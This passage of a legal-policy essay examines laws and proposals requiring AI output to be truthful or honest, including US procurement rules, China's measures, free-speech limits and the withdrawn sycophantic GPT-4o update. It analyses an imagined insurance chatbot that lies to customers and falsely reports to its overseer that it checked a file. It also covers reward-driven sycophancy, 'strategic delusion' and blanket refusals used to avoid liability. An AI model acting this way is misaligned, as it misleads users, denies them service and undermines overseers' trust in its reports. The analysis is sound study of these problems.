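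These legal claims also mostly do not cover a dishonest statement that causes no loss. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the claims manager that it checked the customer's file, and the insurer still pays the customer's claim correctly. The manager has learned to trust reports she should not, but neither the insurer nor the customer has lost any money to recover.

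## Examining rules that demand truthful output directly

General liability law mostly applies after a false answer has harmed someone. A few governments have also demanded that a model's answers be true or accurate in the first place. The main examples are a US order about the AI that federal agencies buy and China's rules for generative AI services.

### The US order on AI for federal agencies

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

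The order's truth-seeking principle requires models to "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle calls for nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can make them easy to find out about by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order has no similar provision for truth-seeking, so a vendor can't make up for false answers by disclosing them.

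The order binds agencies and applies to vendors only through their contracts. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace, so it does not apply to an insurer's chatbot. It also gives private individuals no right to sue.

The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). An agency buying a model must ask the vendor for at least:

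- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles

Model cards often include benchmark scores, but the budget office sets no minimum score. Agencies may ask for more, such as what the developer did to make output factual, or scores measuring a model's "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy". These requests are optional, and the guidance does not define honesty. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

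If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service. A false answer alone doesn't end a contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How the US rules changed in 2026

Agencies wrote the principles into their purchasing rules during 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance mandatory for its contracting officers in May. The Pentagon issued a memo dated 20 October that includes template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

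In January the Pentagon had also ordered its AI office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion for buying AI. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes an objection that the deadline was "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, points out that the Pentagon had not defined the criterion.

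The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, wrote its own contract clause and twice changed how strict it was. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, under the March draft, contractors would "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a model complied with the principles. The June draft required them to ensure it. Contractors objected that they often resell models they did not build. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade coalition as saying that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

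The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It requires only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions and prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The word "truthful" has gone from this duty. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, shows that truthfulness survives elsewhere in the clause:

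- The government may run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses.
- A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model's output materially less truthful.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

The clause also caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order.

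Suppose a federal agency buys the insurance chatbot to answer questions about an insurance programme that the agency runs. The mistaken answer and the lie are both false replies to a factual question, and for each the agency would ask whether the contractor had made reasonable efforts to prevent it. The misleading truth is accurate, though an official might find that it lacks objectivity. The false report is covered too, because the claims manager's question about whether the chatbot had checked the file was factual. An inspector would compare the chatbot's answer with the log. A test of accuracy and a test of honesty would give the same result, because the log records both what happened and what information the chatbot had.

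### China's measures for generative AI

China came close to requiring true output from every public AI service. Its draft rules of April 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), would have required generated content to be "true and accurate". The final version took effect that August, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an unofficial translation.

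| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| False information | Content may not contain it | Content may not include "fake and harmful information" that other laws prohibit |
| Training data | Providers ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more so |
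| After a violation | Filter the content and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and tell the authorities |
| Penalty where no other law sets one | Up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, and suspension | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |

The draft required a result that no developer could have guaranteed in 2023, while the final measures require effort, much as the GSA's clause does three years later. They also don't cover companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. If the insurance chatbot served customers in China, the insurer's provider would need effective measures against both the mistaken answer and the lie. The false report would probably not be covered if it came from an internal tool.

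China also has separate rules on labelling. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The disclosure and content rules both apply to the same output, so a rumour labelled as AI-generated is still prohibited.

Enforcement in 2026 covered both. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign targeted violent content and impersonation as well as false information made with AI, so the total doesn't show how much of the material was untrue. Chatbot services such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen tightened their review of training data and output.

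China has also added rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Among other things, they prohibit rumours, breaches of socialist core values and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

### What these rules check an answer against

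| Rule | Who owes the duty? | What must they deliver? | To whom? | What does one check it against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and guidance | Agencies, and vendors by contract | Truthful answers to factual questions, and documents about the model | People who use the agency's model; the agency | The facts, as the agency judges them |
| GSA clause | Contractor | Reasonable efforts towards accurate and objective answers | The government | The facts, and factors the government determines |
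| China's 2023 measures | Provider of a public service | Effective measures for accuracy, and no prohibited content | The public | The facts, and the official view of what is fake and harmful |
| China's companion rules | Provider | No rumours or other prohibited content | Users | Largely the official view |

None of these rules requires an answer to match the model's own information. The US requirement to acknowledge uncertainty comes closest, but the order ties it to whether reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, not to the model's own uncertainty. A model that internally represents an unsettled question as settled would breach the requirement if it answered without acknowledging uncertainty, even though the answer would be sincere.

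### A state that can require truth can define it

Whoever enforces a rule that AI output must be true has to decide what is true. That power is harmless when the question is about a railway timetable, but people also ask chatbots whether a tax cut raised wages or how many protesters the police shot, and the government has a stake in those answers. If it can punish a company for giving a false answer, it can also punish a company for giving a true one by calling it false.

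The government may not need to punish anyone to influence what a model says. A company that wants its next federal contract can find out which answers annoy officials and train its model to avoid them. Officials don't have to order the change, and users see only an answer that differs slightly from last month's. The effect would also be wider than pressure on a single newspaper, because one adjustment to a popular model changes what millions of people read.

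The wording of the US order partly supports this worry. One of its examples is a real inaccuracy, an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. But its definition of the ideology it says displaces truth also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study and argue about whether unconscious bias affects hiring. A model could summarise their findings accurately and still look ideological to an official.

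*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the GSA's final clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that "unsolicited ideological content" might become code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the accuracy terms to "force the hand of a vendor", but considered the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

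China's 2023 measures prohibit fake and harmful information in the same item that requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values and prohibits harming the nation's image. A chatbot that accurately described a famine could breach the companion rules if its account contradicted the Communist Party's.

The objection goes too far if it rules out every legal judgment about facts. Courts decide every day whether a seller described a car correctly, and somebody has to decide what a home insurance policy covers. The risk is greatest where a duty covers every subject, uses vague terms and leaves the decision to a government with an interest in the answer. The US order has some of these features, but a company can avoid it by not selling to federal agencies, while Chinese law applies to any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public.

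### Free speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts both laws that silence people and laws that make them speak. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag, because no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion.

Businesses have less protection against compelled statements. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services in its advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. A required banner reading "You are talking to an AI assistant" probably meets that standard, but a law that made every chatbot give the government's account of systemic racism would not.

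Banning false statements raises a different problem, because the First Amendment protects some of them. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against lying about military medals. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2012. Four justices wrote that a statement doesn't lose its protection just because it is false, and referred to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

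Governments can still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, which involve more than falsehood, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. Courts would therefore probably uphold a law against chatbots misdescribing the insurance they sell, but would probably strike down one requiring chatbots to tell the truth about everything.

All this assumes that a model's output counts as speech, which courts have not settled. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a companion chatbot's output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. A developer can also argue that training and instructing a model expresses its editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression and said a state may not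 interfere to correct the ideological balance of that selection. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same would hold if an AI made the selection.

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. An agency can insist on an accurate chatbot just as it can insist on an accurate map. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a condition that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt the government's position on prostitution to receive funds. The Court held that the condition reached beyond the work the government was paying for. By analogy, a contract could specify how an agency's copy of a model answers, but a demand that the developer change the model for everyone would be easier to challenge. The executive order comes close to such a demand because it concerns how a model was "developed", and companies often sell the same model to agencies and the public.

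### Would a duty of honesty avoid the problem?

An honesty duty needs no official list of truths if its wording refers only to the model's own information. Suppose a dam burst and killed 4,000 people, but the government insists that only 400 died. A truth mandate could let the government's inspector mark the answer "4,000" as false, while an honesty duty would require her to check what the model's information indicated. If the model had learned from burial records and hospital archives that 4,000 people died, its answer would be honest and the government would have no case. A model would breach the duty if it internally represented 4,000 as correct but answered "400" because it was instructed to.

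Officials could still misuse an honesty duty by making dubious claims about what a model believes. But the company could run the same tests on the same model and contest the result, which would be harder to do if the dispute were about a government's own secrets. An honesty duty would also be subject to the First Amendment. The defendant in United States v. Alvarez knew he was lying and still won, so an American version would be legally safer if it covered only statements in commerce or lies that cause harm.

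The harder test is a model trained to believe something false. Suppose the government makes developers remove the burial records from their training data and add thousands of articles that give the figure as 400. The model then represents 400 as true and answers "400". In the notation used earlier, S = B but B ≠ T, so the answer is honest but wrong. A government that could no longer dictate answers would have a reason to dictate training data instead. China's measures already require providers to increase the "truth" of that data, and whoever judges compliance influences what the models will believe.

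Planting a false belief may be harder than dictating an answer, because facts are connected. The model might still know the town's population before and after the flood, and its answers could imply that thousands of people were missing. If training instilled the false belief only partly, an inspector who followed Ren and colleagues would record that the model had no belief and told no lie. The inconsistency would still give her a reason to examine the training data.

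A company could use the same method. If the software company trained the insurance chatbot on a doctored policy with the flood exclusion removed, the chatbot would honestly tell the customer that she was covered. The company would not breach a duty that covered only the chatbot's honesty. The customer might still sue for deceit, because this time a person at the company knew the answer was false. People misled about the dam would have a much weaker remedy, since the developer could reply that the government had ordered it to train the model that way.

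## Weighing what the rules give developers reason to build

To comply with any of these laws, the software company behind the insurance chatbot has to turn the legal wording into something its engineers can build, test and show to an inspector.

| Duty | What engineers build | How the company shows compliance | Would a more honest model be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | A banner and timed reminders | Screenshots and test chats | No, the banner is separate from the model |
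| Don't claim to be human | A filter for questions about identity, or training | Replies to test questions | Often, unless its instructions describe it as human |
| Mark AI output | A watermark, signed metadata and a detector | Detection error rates | No |
| Respond to users at risk of suicide | A classifier, a crisis message and refusals | A published protocol and a count of referrals | No |
| Limit flattery of minors | Age checks and training against excessive praise | Test conversations | Partly, since sincere praise can be excessive too |
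| Avoid deceptive techniques (EU) | Safeguards and tests for patterns of deception | Test results and warnings to users | Partly, since a true answer can mislead |
| Report deception of the developer (SB 53) | Monitoring and log review | Incident reports | No, though there would be less to report |
| Describe products correctly | Access to current documents and checks on answers | Answers compared with the documents | Partly, since an honest model still makes mistakes |

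None of these duties requires honesty training. Such training would help most with the ban on claiming to be human, but engineers can also enforce that ban with a filter, without retraining the model.

A draft of California's SB 1119 came closer. As of June 2026, it would have required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee. The draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The chatbot's lie about flood cover fits that definition fairly well. Such a rule would be hard to enforce with a filter, because "yes, you're covered" can be sycophantic in one conversation and correct in another. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. The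 signed act instead refers to excessive praise or flattery.

### What it takes to mark text

The EU's code on marking (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires signatories to provide a detector for every marking technique they use, free of charge in most cases. Signatories must measure the detectors' error rates on their own system's output and on other content. They must also check whether the marks survive paraphrasing, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. By 2 February 2027, their detectors must work with those of other companies, for instance through a shared service. Signatories must also document all this, train staff and repeat the tests after launch.

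Anthropic described its own approach on 14 August 2026 in *How Claude's text watermark works*. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words instead of the usual random number. Readers can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. The method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

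Suppose the insurance chatbot runs on Claude and writes, "Unfortunately, your policy excludes river floods." "Sadly" would work as well as "unfortunately", so the watermark can use that choice. It should not change "excludes" to "covers", because that would change the meaning. Anthropic says factual passages carry less of the watermark for this reason. But a model that has misread the policy and gives "covers" a high probability will write it with or without a watermark.

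Marking has also had a small commercial cost. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some critics argued that steering word choices must make the writing worse. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its internal tests.

The company's public account of its compliance, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists the models that watermark their text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anyone can check a file's metadata with a free tool, but only some businesses and groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers can use the text detector.

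An inspector could verify each of those details. The customer by the river would get more use from a list of how often each model contradicts its own information, but Article 50 gives nobody a reason to compile one. The code doesn't produce the evidence for such a list either. Signatories may log their system's output to help identify it later, but Bontcheva and colleagues limit the logging to output and rule out any general commitment to keep prompts. The input needed to identify a lie may therefore be missing.

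### Crisis messages and refusals

The state laws on companion chatbots lead developers to do different work. Oregon's law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, interrupt the conversation with a referral to crisis services and file annual reports, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). From July 2027, operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

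An operator would typically meet these duties with a classifier (a program that sorts messages by risk) and a prepared reply. Honesty training can't replace these measures, because an honest model could accurately answer a question about lethal doses.

Referrals are also much easier to count than false statements. Suppose a chatbot describes customers' insurance cover in 10,000 conversations a month. A developer can count any crisis referrals it makes with a single database query. But someone has to compare each description with the customer's policy to count the false ones, which takes 833 hours at five minutes each. Counting the lies takes longer, because the reviewer also has to examine what information the chatbot had. A second AI could do much of the reading, but someone would have to check its work.

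Crisis referrals are easy to count, but the count can be a poor measure, because a chatbot that sends a crisis message to everyone who says a deadline is "killing" them will generate many referrals. California's law tries to prevent this by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filters will not be enough.

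### Why honesty might lose out

A company with limited staff will probably start with work that avoids a fine and that it can show to an inspector. Labels and crisis protocols meet both conditions. Refusals also help, because a chatbot that answers every question about insurance cover with "please call our office" never misdescribes a policy.

Users may also reward sycophancy. The Assembly committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did. Users of sycophantic AI came to trust it more and wanted to use it more. The researchers concluded that this creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist".

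Developers' own tests can add to the problem by rewarding guesses. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know. If the test deducted half a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 on average, and admitting ignorance would be the better choice. Developers are free to change the scoring, but no disclosure rule gives them a reason to do so.

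Legal and commercial pressure are separate forces, and the argument becomes too simple when it treats them as one. Refusals reduce legal risk but irritate customers, so commercial pressure often discourages them. Users seem to reward agreement. Both pressures can make models less honest, since an honest answer is harder to document than a refusal and less pleasant to read than a compliment.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

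The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

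In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem partly to training. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

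A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A frank answer about the cafe scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the total rewards are:

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

The frank answer scores higher when w is below 0.375. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody asked for it and quality still counts for more than half of the score.

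Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily. Some of the staff who test new models by hand thought this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

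That ranking of tests is good evidence that a developer can put other goals ahead of honesty, but weak evidence that disclosure rules caused this, because neither Article 50 nor the state companion laws of 2025 and 2026 applied yet. Those rules wouldn't have prevented the problem either, since ChatGPT's users already knew they were talking to an AI.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version it restored was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025.

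In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. By October the company was under commercial pressure again. The head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

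In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter had no legal force. The 2026 laws on flattery in Washington, California and New York are binding, but they are meant to protect minors.

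### Evidence on the other side

Developers work on honesty without a law that requires it. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, three years before OpenAI's failed update. The Assembly committee's point about tests that reward guessing comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, after users complained, so market pressure worked against flattery once it became obvious. Subtler flattery might not have drawn the same complaints, since users in the trial had liked the update.

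The people who pay for models also want them to be reliable, but their interests don't always match those of the people who read the answers. The insurer pays for the chatbot and would pay more for one that doesn't report file checks it never made, because the false report deceives the insurer itself. The lie helps the insurer keep the premium of the customer it deceives, at least until she sues or complains. Commercial demand should therefore do more to prevent the false report than the lie.

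The claim that labelling takes money away from honesty research needs figures on spending or staff. OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophancy episode and Anthropic's two accounts of marking contain none. A useful comparison would show how many people worked on labelling and on honesty research before and after August 2026, at companies that do and don't sell in the EU.

Without such figures, there are reasons to doubt that the effect is large at big developers. Anthropic adapted a published method, and its watermark applies at the model level, so it covers every product that uses a supported model. The people who build detectors may not be the ones who would otherwise study deception. A firm with ten employees is more likely to have to choose between the two kinds of work, although the code lets it rely on a watermark that its model supplier has built and tested.

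The difficulty of measuring honesty doesn't fully explain why the law favours labels either. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the code sets out how to mark AI content before common evaluation standards have fully emerged, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. Bontcheva and colleagues accept documented internal testing, subject to review by the authorities, until recognised benchmarks exist. Lawmakers could have asked for evidence of honesty on the same terms.

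## Drafting an honesty duty that can be enforced

A legislature that wanted to require honesty from AI models could start from two detailed academic proposals, one from 2021 and one from 2024. Both are mainly about truth, but they address most of the problems of drafting an honesty duty.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements they should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The system's reasons for making the statement are irrelevant.

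Evaluators would first estimate how likely a statement is to be false, using all the evidence available when they evaluate it. They would then ask whether an AI with access to the same information as the system could have recognised this when the statement was made. The paper suggests answering the second question by comparing the system with similar ones. Suppose a chatbot that sells hats tells a customer that the hats block almost all UV light, when they block only one kind, UVB. If nearly all other sales chatbots would give a more truthful answer about the same hats, or admit that they don't know, the statement was negligent.

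In another version, evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the insurance chatbot's mistaken answer 0.05. If the benchmark systems read the policy and give the answer 0.1, it was a negligent falsehood. If they give it 0.6, most AI systems would probably misread the clause on escaping water, and the answer was false but excusable.

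The test doesn't depend on how capable the particular chatbot is, because if it did, companies could escape liability by using weak ones. The standard also rises as AI improves. But comparison works badly if every insurer has the same incentive to have its chatbot reassure customers, since the chatbots may all make the same false statement. The evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but that would cost more.

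Two kinds of body would apply the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release and would need extensive access to it. Adjudicators would judge statements that people challenge after release and would need recordings of those statements and their context. Cheap software could handle most challenges, and expert panels could decide the doubtful ones.

### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, start from a different harm. They define careless speech as text that a model generates in reply to a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of these defects:

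- factual errors or inventions
- reliance on a single viewpoint where others exist
- missing context that readers need
- no sign of uncertainty where there should be one
- no sources
- references that don't come from the text they cite
- inaccurate summaries of sources

This definition covers all four insurance cases, including the true but misleading answer, which leaves out vital context. It doesn't distinguish the lie from the mistaken answer. Wachter and colleagues assume that models have no intentions, so they locate the carelessness in the provider's design choices.

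The harm the researchers have in mind builds up slowly, from errors only an expert would notice. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia, mostly by replacing English words one at a time. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote something like English in a comic accent.

Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for an existing duty to tell the truth and found only limited ones. Journalists must be reliable, advertisers must describe products accurately, and scientists must report their research honestly. National laws require archives to keep accurate records. A provider of a general-purpose model doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, although people increasingly use chatbots as they would a library.

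The closest precedent was a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" alongside the name of a food supplement company's chairman. The court held that users expect such suggestions to have a real connection with the name, even though they come from other people's searches. But Google only had to act once someone told it about the problem. The chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, so that reasoning doesn't cover a falsehood that damages nobody's reputation, such as a false account of a medieval flood.

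They therefore propose a new duty for providers of general-purpose models and of products built on them. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on diverse sources, report publicly on how they do this and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. A summary by the University of Oxford (2024) also lists openness about training data, fact-checking functions and confidence scores.

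| | *Truthful AI* | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The developer or the organisation using the system, depending on who caused the falsehood | Providers of models and of products built on them |
| What must they deliver? | Output free of negligent falsehoods | Steps that make output more accurate and balanced |
| To whom? | Anyone who receives the statement | Users and the public |
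| What does one check it against? | The facts, and what other AI systems could have recognised | Mostly the provider's own procedures |

The 2024 proposal avoids making any single body the judge of truth, but this makes it harder to enforce. The software company could publish its sources, consult the public and still supply a chatbot that lies about flood cover.

### Truth or honesty

*Truthful AI* gives several reasons for preferring truth to honesty as the standard. Evaluators can check a statement against the facts without deciding what the system believes. A developer could avoid an honesty test by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. A large system may also resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false.

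The most serious risk the paper raises is "strategic delusion". If training rewards the insurance chatbot for renewals and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs, the chatbot could satisfy both pressures by coming to believe that "escaping water" includes river floods. It could then honestly tell a customer that the policy covers river floods when it does not.

An honesty duty also has advantages. It doesn't require an official list of truths, and it suits questions that can be answered only from the model's own records, such as whether it opened a file. It also addresses lies, which will make up a larger share of models' false statements if current trends continue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that hallucinations by the most advanced models have decreased while researchers have documented cases of strategic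 dishonesty.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what a model assesses to be true. A drafter can reduce this problem by using mainly documents and logs to define what information the model had, with tests of its internal states only as additional evidence. Existing law on accuracy can continue to cover sincere mistakes.

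### Which assertions, and how much fault

Both proposals favour broad coverage. *Truthful AI* proposes judging what a system said without asking whether it harmed anyone, because tracing harm is expensive and many deceived people never find out. Wachter and colleagues argue that a narrow duty would miss harms that come from millions of small errors.

But a duty covering every assertion would subject even a chatbot's wrong guess about the age of a bridge to regulation. In the United States, it would also be more likely to violate the First Amendment. A materiality test, borrowed from consumer law, would cover only assertions likely to affect someone's decision. This would leave much careless speech lawful, which is a real drawback. It still seems the better choice for a first statute, because regulators could gain experience with cases like the flood answer, which someone can check against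 the policy.

The drafter must also decide how much fault to require:

- **Strict liability** would make the company pay for every material falsehood, however careful it was. This is simple and helps victims, but the cheapest way to avoid paying is to answer fewer questions.
- **Negligence** would excuse some errors. In *Truthful AI* the word describes the statement and not the company's conduct, so even a careful company would be liable if other systems would have answered correctly.
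- **A duty of process** would require steps such as testing and monitoring. Companies can comply with certainty, but they may end up with good paperwork and a dishonest model.

A duty to take reasonable measures falls between a negligence standard and a requirement to follow set procedures. No company can guarantee that its model never lies, but it can test for lies, stop rewarding them in training and correct those it finds.

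None of these options requires proof that a model intended to deceive. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that courts can apply objective standards to agents that have no intentions.

### Who owes the duty, and to whom

*Truthful AI* assigns responsibility according to the cause of the falsehood. The software company is responsible if it trained the chatbot to value renewals over truth, and the insurer is responsible if it instructed the chatbot never to mention exclusions. If both relied on an outside source that they had good reason to trust, neither should face a penalty. A company that gives its own system misleading information can't use this excuse.

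The provider and the insurer should each be responsible for what they control. If the duty fell only on the provider, the insurer would be free to write bad instructions. But the insurer shouldn't bear the whole duty either, because it can't retrain the model.

Customers need protection because they lose money when they believe a false answer, and overseers need it because they can't correct what a system hides from them. *Governing AI Agents* argues that the common-law duty to act honestly is highly relevant to AI agents, because it deals with situations where one side knows much more than the other. The claims manager is in that position when she asks whether the chatbot opened the file, and a duty owed only to consumers would not protect her.

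### Fiction, doubt and secrets

A user who asks for a story has agreed to read things that aren't true. *Truthful AI* would let a system introduce a story as fiction and then write freely, but that introduction wouldn't excuse a false statement a week later. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), makes consent the test. It defines deception as attempting to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The same test works for role-play.

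*Truthful AI* would allow a system to make almost any claim if it states enough doubt. The system could even say that the Earth is flat, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. An honesty duty must also require the doubt to be genuine. A chatbot that has correctly read the flood exclusion should breach the duty if it answers "You're probably covered."

An honesty duty should let a model refuse to reveal confidential information, but the model has to refuse consistently. If an assistant declines to discuss its owner's health only when he is ill, the refusal reveals his illness. When the law requires an omission, *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow human aspirations and not human flaws, recommends omitting as little as the law allows and telling users that something has been left out. If the law prohibits that notice too, the company should publish a general description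 of the restrictions. Where a government requires models to endorse false claims, developers cannot comply honestly, according to the paper, so they must either obey or leave the market.

Well-meant lies are harder to exclude. A chatbot might exaggerate the flood risk so that a customer buys insurance she needs. *Truthful AI* accepts that some falsehoods do good and considers tightly controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order. *Position* would treat deception for someone's benefit as a violation, just like flattery. The stricter rule is safer for a commercial chatbot, because an insurer could describe almost any sales lie as good for the customer.

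### Holding developers to their published standards

Some developers have already published standards of honesty, and a regulator could try to enforce them without waiting for a new statute. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. It rules out even white lies, and although honesty isn't one of its hard constraints, Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

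The FTC could act against a company that claims its model follows such a standard when the model regularly doesn't, just as it can with other advertising. It has long acted against companies that break their own privacy policies. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has a similar rule for traders who say they are bound by a code of conduct, but it applies only if the commitment is firm and can be verified.

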